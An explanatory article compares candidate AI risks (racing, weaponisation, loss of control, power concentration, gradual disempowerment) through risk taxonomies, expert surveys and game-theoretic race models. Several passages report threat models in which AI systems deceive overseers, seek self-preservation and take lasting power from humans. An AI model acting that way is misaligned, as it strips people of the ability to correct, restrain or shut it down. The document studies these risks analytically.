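# Which AI risks deserve priority: racing, weaponisation and the rival candidates

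## What does it mean to call one AI risk the main one?

The harms people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) range from an unfair loan decision to human extinction. Researchers, companies and governments who take the larger harms seriously mostly accept that there are several, but disagree about which deserves attention first. The order matters because a government that mainly fears a terrorist with a capable chatbot will write different laws, and fund different research, from one that mainly fears an AI race with a rival state.

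Seven candidates recur in the debate. Racing means developing or deploying AI faster, or less carefully, than one would without rivals. Companies race for customers and investment, and states race for military and economic advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes racing as pressure to deploy AI unsafely even though this serves nobody's interest.

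Weaponisation is the use of AI to attack people or systems, and it can be criminal or military. Criminals or terrorists might use an AI system to break into a power grid or build a pathogen. Armed forces might use one to choose targets, or to direct a battle faster than an enemy can respond. Criminal weaponisation is the gravest kind of misuse, a broader term for any harm that a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to cause.

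Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there would be "no clear path to regaining control". The usual explanation for how this might happen is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

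The remaining candidate risks could arise without an AI rebelling or a terrorist using one. Power concentration means that a few people, companies or governments gain lasting dominance through AI. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and colleagues work, points to surveillance and autonomous weapons as likely tools for this. Gradual disempowerment means that humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces their labour, judgement and consent, with no single decisive event. Everyday harms are already happening and include fraud, fake images, unreliable answers and damage to some people's job prospects.

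### Accidents, misuse and structure

Until about 2019, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, especially with malicious intent. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels describe only the last step in the chain of causes leading to a harm. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which covers the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions about technology.

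Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm. If a different motive in a malicious person or more patience in an engineer would have prevented it, "misuse" or "accident" describes it well enough. In many situations, though, such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

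Structure and AI influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines by sifting sensor data, a state that feared for its weapons would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. War could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned, was misused or took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

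Structure can also cause what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

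The structural category is too broad, because some incentive lies behind almost every harm. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of a technical safety report, narrows it to harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. It also splits the old accident category into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its output will cause harm, and ordinary testing and backup systems work well against this. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. The split is an improvement because a car that fails to see a pedestrian and a system that deceives its overseers call for quite different engineering.

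### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues instead sort risks by source, giving each of their four categories a type of cause. Malicious use is an intentional cause, and the AI race is an environmental or structural one. Organisational risks are accidental, and arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the institutions that build them. Rogue AIs are an internal cause, because the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than its makers is inherent in the technology.

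Organisational risk is a separate category because disasters also happen where competition is weak. The Center for AI Safety cites the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union. On this view, an AI developer with no rivals could still leak a dangerous model or overlook a fault.

The four headings that Hendrycks and colleagues use are broader than their names suggest. Weaponisation falls under two of them, with bioterrorism under malicious use, and autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the AI race. Malicious use also includes power concentration, while the AI race includes mass unemployment and human dependence on AI, which come close to gradual disempowerment. Someone who picks "AI race" as the main risk may therefore have in mind hasty product launches, autonomous weapons or an economy that no longer needs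 people.

Other lists divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three headings: malicious use, malfunctions (which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability), and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Its chapter on risks has no heading for racing. Chin (2025) surveyed more than a dozen such overviews in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and judged the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

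A hypothetical example shows why this matters. A company learns that a rival will release a stronger model within weeks. It brings its release forward and postpones a security upgrade that would have taken a month. Intruders copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. A copy reaches an extremist group, which strips out the safeguards and uses the model to plan an attack that kills thousands.

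A police officer would call this misuse, which fits the last step in the chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would look to an earlier step, the competition that made a month's delay seem unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues, who sketch a very similar sequence, would find three of their four headings in it: a race, a failure of organisation and a malicious user. The fourth would also apply if the extremists had set the model loose to pursue a destructive goal by itself. Tighter security would have stopped the attack, and an agreement between the two companies or a successful police operation might have too. All three labels are correct, and arguing over which is the real one cannot settle where to spend money.

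### Pathways and risk factors

Much of the confusion comes from comparing different kinds of things. One kind is the pathway, a sequence of events that leads from the development or use of AI to a specific large harm. Chin describes a pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

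A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability or severity of harm along one or more pathways. This usage follows the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord explained that people usually divide threats to humanity into silos, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and so overlook conditions that cut across them. His leading example is war between great powers. He said that if such a war could be ruled out for the coming century, perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear. That figure is his own judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows how a risk factor can be assessed by asking how much total risk would fall without it. Ord also thinks climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat to human survival, and he names mass unemployment caused by AI as another possible factor.

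Medicine has the same distinction. Lung cancer kills people, and smoking increases deaths from both lung cancer and heart disease. It makes little sense to ask whether lung cancer or smoking kills more people, because many deaths would be counted under both.

Racing is mainly a risk factor, meaning that it does harm by making a theft, an accident, a war or a loss of control more likely. Criminal weaponisation, by contrast, is a family of pathways to catastrophe. Some candidates are both. A war fought with AI is a catastrophe in its own right, and it also gives every government involved a reason to take chances with the next system. "Racing is the main risk" and "engineered pandemics are the main risk" can therefore both be true, although how much of the harm to attribute to racing needs careful calculation.

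### Five meanings of "main"

Even among pathways, "main" can mean several things. If it means most probable, everyday harms come first, since they have already happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records up to August 2026 from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Such records are good evidence about frequent harms but nearly useless for assessing a catastrophe that would be the first of its kind. The same publication notes that evidence and severity differ across the key risks.

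If "main" means most severe, the order changes. Holden Karnofsky, who worked through a long list of candidates in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, remarked that the other issues seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity. His remark is about how bad that outcome would be and is not evidence that it is likely. People who disagree with him often doubt the likelihood without disputing the severity.

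Some people call a risk the main one because they expect it soonest. The Singapore Consensus of August 2026 reports growing evidence of abilities that could undermine human control, but holds that current systems are still not capable enough for a full loss of control. On biological misuse, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an April 2026 expert statement warning that AI is already lowering the expertise an attacker would need. Someone who ranks by date might therefore put criminal weaponisation ahead. But a later danger may need work sooner if its defence takes longer to develop. If a defence takes ten years to develop and the danger is eight years off, the defence will be two years late even if work starts now.

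A fourth meaning is the largest underlying cause, and racing has its strongest claim to be the main risk in this sense. The test is how much total risk would fall if the condition went away, which Ord asks about war.

In the last meaning, the main risk is the best target for the next unit of effort, such as a research post, a grant or an hour of a minister's time. That depends on the risk's size, its tractability (how much of it a given amount of extra effort would remove) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives, compared with how much would be useful). Karnofsky puts misalignment first for a mix of these reasons. He thinks the risk is significant, sees real hope of avoiding it and believes people underrate it. He also calls it enormously important who leads the way on advanced AI, but he has reservations about working on that problem directly, partly because urging one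 government to compete may prompt others to start their own projects. The report behind *Risk Areas* similarly concentrates on misuse and misalignment as the most significant risks that are also addressable. It leaves structural risks to wider society, a choice that reflects what an AI developer can fix more than how large those risks are.

### Agreement on probabilities, disagreement on rank

Two people can agree on the probability of every event and still rank the events differently. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume a world population of eight billion. An event's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

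| Event | Deaths if it happens | Chance within 10 years | Expected deaths, 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Expected deaths, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack using AI | 1 million | 20% | 200,000 | 40% | 400,000 |
| War that AI helps to start | 100 million | 5% | 5 million | 10% | 10 million |
| Loss of control ending in extinction | 8 billion | 0.01% | 800,000 | 2% | 160 million |

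Time horizon alone can change which risk ranks first. Over ten years the war has the highest expected toll, but over fifty years loss of control does, by a factor of sixteen. The horizon matters most for dangers that persist from year to year. With a constant annual probability *p*, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The forum post *What is existential security* therefore argues that even a very low risk practically guarantees an eventual catastrophe if it never falls. The risk from a danger confined to one period, such as the years in which AI overtakes human abilities, stops accumulating when that period ends.

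People who set different harm thresholds can also name different main risks. Someone who asks for the likeliest event with at least a million deaths will name the terrorist attack, which has a 20% chance over ten years. Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk mentions "several million fatalities or severe disruption to the social and political global order". The attack doesn't meet the first half of that definition, and the war is the likeliest event that does. The threshold for existential risk is higher still. Ord defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover or a dystopia with no way out. Loss of control is the only risk in the table that meets this definition, though the war might still count as a risk factor.

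The third source of division is moral. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, the step from the first outcome to the second is far larger, with 7.9 billion deaths against a further 80 million in the step to the third. Parfit held that the last step is much worse, because survivors could have rebuilt and all later generations depend on them. In the ten-year column, a person who shares his view will rank loss of control above the war in that column if they give extinction more than 6.25 times the weight of the deaths it causes directly. A person who gives future generations no such weight will still rank the war first.

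Measuring risks by deaths is another choice. A permanent dictatorship built on AI surveillance might kill few people, and gradual disempowerment might kill none, so both would rank near the bottom of any table like this one. Someone could rank either one first without thinking it more likely than others do, because they regard losing freedom or influence over the future as a catastrophe in itself.

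## How do experts rank the risks?

Pollsters have often asked AI experts how dangerous the technology is, but have seldom asked them to compare the dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk to do so. The panel expected racing, weaponisation and AI systems with dangerous capabilities to do equally severe harm by 2030, but rated weaponisation more likely than racing to cause a catastrophe. Pollsters who asked different people different questions got other rankings, and racing hardly appeared in one survey.

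### How the panel worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The aim is to resolve disagreements caused by misread definitions, so that only real disagreements remain. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all of them. Panellists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. University staff were the largest group, and only nine panellists worked for companies that build frontier models.

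The 24 risks came from a catalogue that condenses 1,725 entries in 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains.

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
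| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from many AI systems interacting |

In the catalogue, "competitive dynamics" means racing by companies or states. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers weaponisation of every kind, from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf AI tool. "Dangerous capabilities" refers to an AI system's ability to deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or spread copies of itself. A malicious user, a misaligned system or a malfunction might then cause the harm.

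Panellists scored only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, a hypothetical panellist who put 5% on negligible harm, 15% on minor, 30% on substantial, 30% on severe and 20% on catastrophic would give the risk an expected severity of 3.45.

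The levels applied to ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. For financial loss, severe losses ran from $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic losses began at $100 billion. An outcome could also count as catastrophic without meeting either threshold, for example if democracy collapsed worldwide.

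Panellists did this exercise for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments would keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, but the researchers left each panellist to imagine what those efforts would be.

These were the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual:

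| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

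Misalignment, the usual explanation for a loss of control, was not in the top five, though the panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, slightly above that of competitive dynamics. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

### How firm is the order?

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, on a scale where a whole point separates severe harm from catastrophic harm. The probabilities differ more, but all five intervals include 17.5%. With this much overlap, another panel recruited in the same way could easily have put the five risks in a different order, though the overlap does not prove that the risks are equal.

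The two measures also weigh outcomes differently. Mean severity treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from negligible to minor harm counts as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. In the invented case above, a 20% chance of catastrophe went with a score of 3.45. A second expert could reach the same score with only 12% on catastrophe by putting 37% on severe harm, 37% on substantial, 12% on minor and 2% on negligible. But a catastrophic death toll is more than ten thousand times the highest toll that counts as substantial. The catastrophe column is therefore more useful to anyone who cares mainly about the number of deaths, and racing comes fourth of the five there.

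Some of the categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Their definition of misalignment also mentions dangerous capabilities, so a person who most fears loss of control could express that fear in either category. Racing poses another problem because it is mainly a risk factor. Panellists said that race pressure makes the gravest other risks worse, so the scores for weapons or misalignment may already include part of its harm.

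Panellists rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, about eight of the 24 on average, so each risk was scored by a different group of people. There were 125 self-declared experts on misalignment, 84 on weapons and cyberattacks, 68 on competitive dynamics and 34 on environmental harm. People who spend their careers on a danger may well rate it higher than outsiders would. If specialists in one field are more easily alarmed than specialists in another, the ranking will partly reflect that difference.

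A separate vote avoided this problem by letting every panellist choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality followed with 21.6% each. Competitive dynamics, joint first on severity, was not among the five most chosen. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth on severity but eighth in the vote.

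Weaponisation has its clearest lead of the study in this vote, but the lead is modest. If panellists had spread their three choices evenly over the 24 risks, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them. Weaponisation drew about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out of their top three. The catalogue may also have split the votes of people worried about AI's effect on public debate, since it gave that concern three entries and weapons only one.

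### What counts as a catastrophe

The 10% figure has attracted the most attention. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the team behind the study, lists it first among the findings and adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release, begins instead with the threat to national security, finance and information technology. That finding comes from separate ratings of which sectors are most exposed, and doesn't show which risk is largest.

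Whether 10% is alarming depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is low by the standards of this debate. Equating $100 billion in losses with a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some estimates already put yearly damage above that level. Over five years, $100 billion is only $20 billion a year. One panellist, explaining a rating for false information, put scam losses in Australia alone at around $10 billion a year and doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, many ordinary frauds could together count as a "catastrophe", and the catalogue also listed fraud as a separate risk.

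The wording of the scale may therefore have favoured risks whose harms are easy to add up. It also makes the results hard to compare with forecasts of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that counted only catastrophes killing at least 800 million people. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap between these estimates and the study's results comes from the tournaments' narrower definition. Some may come from who was asked, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (forecasters with a proven record of accuracy) do. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do.

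The 18 probabilities also can't be combined into an overall risk, because the panel gave no joint estimate. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

The ranking's five-year horizon also gives more weight to dangers that existing AI systems could already cause, and less to loss of control and gradual disempowerment, which depend on much more capable systems or on slow social change.

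### The effect of mitigation

Racing stands out most in the second scenario, where pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. Weapons and dangerous capabilities each fell by a little over 40%, to 12%, and misalignment fell to 9%. Power centralisation fell less, to 11%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, although neither was in the original top five.

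Saeri and colleagues are cautious about concluding that slowing the race offers the largest return on extra effort, partly because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. That can't fully explain the result for racing, which started lower than weapons and fell slightly further. A larger problem with the conclusion is that the scenario supposes companies and governments make cost-effective efforts, which a race discourages. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. The 7% may show how small the danger would be if competitors cooperated, but it doesn't show that cooperation is easy to bring about.

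The panel's scores rank the risks by perceived danger under two loosely described futures. The panel did not judge which measures would work, what they would cost or how hard each risk would be to reduce, so a government would need other evidence to turn the scores into a budget.

### Safety researchers in 2020

An older survey shows how much a ranking can depend on the way the subject is divided. The survey went to 135 researchers from leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had caused it.

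Three of the five named scenarios involved misalignment. In the first, a single hostile superintelligence quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence and eventually take it from humans for good. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The other two scenarios were a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

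The median estimates for the five scenarios were nearly the same, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios". Individually, war and misuse look as dangerous as a hostile superintelligence. But the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, so misalignment ranks well ahead of war and misuse if it is counted as one risk. Racing was not an option, presumably because it is a risk factor and not a pathway.

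The medians also hide strong disagreement. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Confidence was low, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT by two years. Its questions assumed a catastrophe, so the answers don't show how likely one is.

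### What worries AI researchers at large

Most people who build or study AI do not specialise in its risks, and their worries look different from those of specialists. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic.

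Malicious use came first, but with only 10.6% of answers. Next were incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control drew 4.0%, power concentration 3.9% and existential risk 3.4%. Geopolitics, which covers international competition and conflict, drew 0.2%, or about seven people. Complaints about the profit motive (3.2%) and the speed of development (1.6%) come close to describing a race between companies, but counting all of them would bring racing to only about 5%.

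The Delphi panel ranked racing joint first for severity. Its members were risk specialists answering more than a year later, which may explain some of the difference, but the form of the question probably matters too. People asked to name one worry tend to name a harm, such as fraud or unemployment, rather than a risk factor. The Delphi panellists were given a list that included competitive dynamics, described as increasing the risk of unsafe AI systems.

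O'Donovan and colleagues see their results as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate, and as evidence that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology. The wide range of answers supports this view. However, the 3.4% figure may be too low, because related topics were counted separately. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and disempowerment could bring the total to 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That is an upper limit, since one answer could fall under several headings and some of these answers had little to do with catastrophe.

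The survey also has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Answers also depended strongly on respondents' opinions about the future of AI. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

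A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts seems to point the other way. In it, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Half of them gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential threat as their starting point. If others who shared his view also declined, their absence will have raised the estimates. O’Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint about the framing.

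The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because their figures measure different things. The 3.4% is the share of people whose greatest worry was existential risk, while the 5% is the probability that a typical respondent assigned to one outcome. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation. DailyAI reported that over 70% of the AI Impacts respondents were seriously concerned about nearer problems, including deepfakes, engineered weapons, authoritarian control and economic inequality. Neither survey asked respondents to compare the size of these risks directly, so their results don't establish which one researchers consider the largest.

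### Why experts disagree

AI experts often start from different ideas of what AI is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that someone can always switch off. The other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself.

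The two outlooks suggest different rankings of the risks, although Field did not ask for one. Anyone who sees AI as a tool has good reason to put weaponisation or careless use first, since a tool does damage through the people who use it. Loss of control can rank first only for someone who thinks an AI system could act against its users. The Delphi panel included both kinds of expert. One member, commenting on misalignment, wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals, while others feared a rapid catastrophe. An average hides such a split. If half of a panel says 2% and the other half says 32%, the mean is 17%, which is nobody's estimate.

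According to Field, some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (15%, against 41% of the rest).

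These figures fit Field's explanation, but they fit the reverse equally well, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. About one in ten people answered Field's invitation, and most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. The more worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could also accuse them of ignorance.

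Field also ran a small experiment in which participants were randomly assigned one of four short texts to read. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, including a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the data did not show that any of the texts had an effect. If lack of information were the main cause of disagreement, the warnings should have changed opinions more. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 of the 111 participants continued to the part of the survey after the reading.

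## How could a race make AI more dangerous?

A developer that hurries keeps most of the gains, while everyone shares the added danger. Economists call harm that falls on other people a negative externality, and a race between AI developers could create a very large one.

Here is an example with invented figures. Three AI companies are each worth $300 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three. One of them can earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model early, but $4 billion of that comes from customers it takes from the other two. The early release also raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That costs the company $3 billion on average, so it still comes out ahead and releases the model. The three companies together gain $1 billion but take on an expected loss of $9 billion. If all three release early, their gains from one another cancel out, the chance of catastrophe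 rises by three points, and each company ends up $8 billion worse off on average than if none had released early. These figures leave out losses to anyone outside the companies.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a fuller model on this idea. In the model, three companies pass through the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule sets the share of computing power that each may spend on making its models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce that speed. The results therefore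 illustrate how much a race could matter, but they aren't evidence that real companies behave this way.

Delay helps in Gan's model because it gives safety research more time. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous, so the case against racing depends on safety research making progress. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, going slower could make a catastrophe more likely.

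### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of the problem that is more than ten years older than Gan's. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

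Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of building a safe AI. If it holds back, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. Overtaking pays when

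*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake, which is *s* = Δ/*e*. If its lead, Δ, is at least *e*, it can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, there is no danger. The technology and the teams' skills are the same in each case, so only the teams' dislike of losing to each other changes the risk. A larger lead also reduces the risk. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

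Armstrong and colleagues then averaged the danger over many possible races, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
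| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team that knows nobody's capability has a one in *n* chance of winning against *n* − 1 similar rivals. Cutting safety a little raises that chance by the same amount however many rivals there are. The cut does harm only when the team would have won anyway, which becomes rarer as rivals multiply. Each team therefore settles on a safety level of µ/(*en*), which falls as *n* rises. More teams can reduce the danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In this case, with µ at 6 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

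Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has to take risks to stay in front. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualify this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing for a dangerous military technology. They find that information about rivals can also reduce risk, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less.

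### Would a well-informed racer stop?

At an enmity of 1, the teams in the 2013 model accept an 80% chance of disaster even though they know the odds exactly. But that level of enmity is extreme, because few people would consider a competitor's safe and useful AI as bad as a disaster that kills them too.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that AI developers are in a race, in the sense of a contest that rewards speed. In an earlier article for TIME, she pointed out that the winner may be the advanced AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities hurry because they believe it is in their interest, but they could be wrong.

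The probability of catastrophe that would justify pausing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates this threshold for two rivals. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe AI, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *p* the chance that the AI turns out to be uncontrollable. If the other side has paused, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%; for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. One reader objected that an individual leader might value victory far more highly, since a superintelligent AI could save that person from dying of old age.

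Below the threshold, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Above it, they are in a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each goes for the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. Similarly, each AI developer does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by building if its rival builds, so understanding the danger gives a developer a reason to stop only if it expects its rival to stop too.

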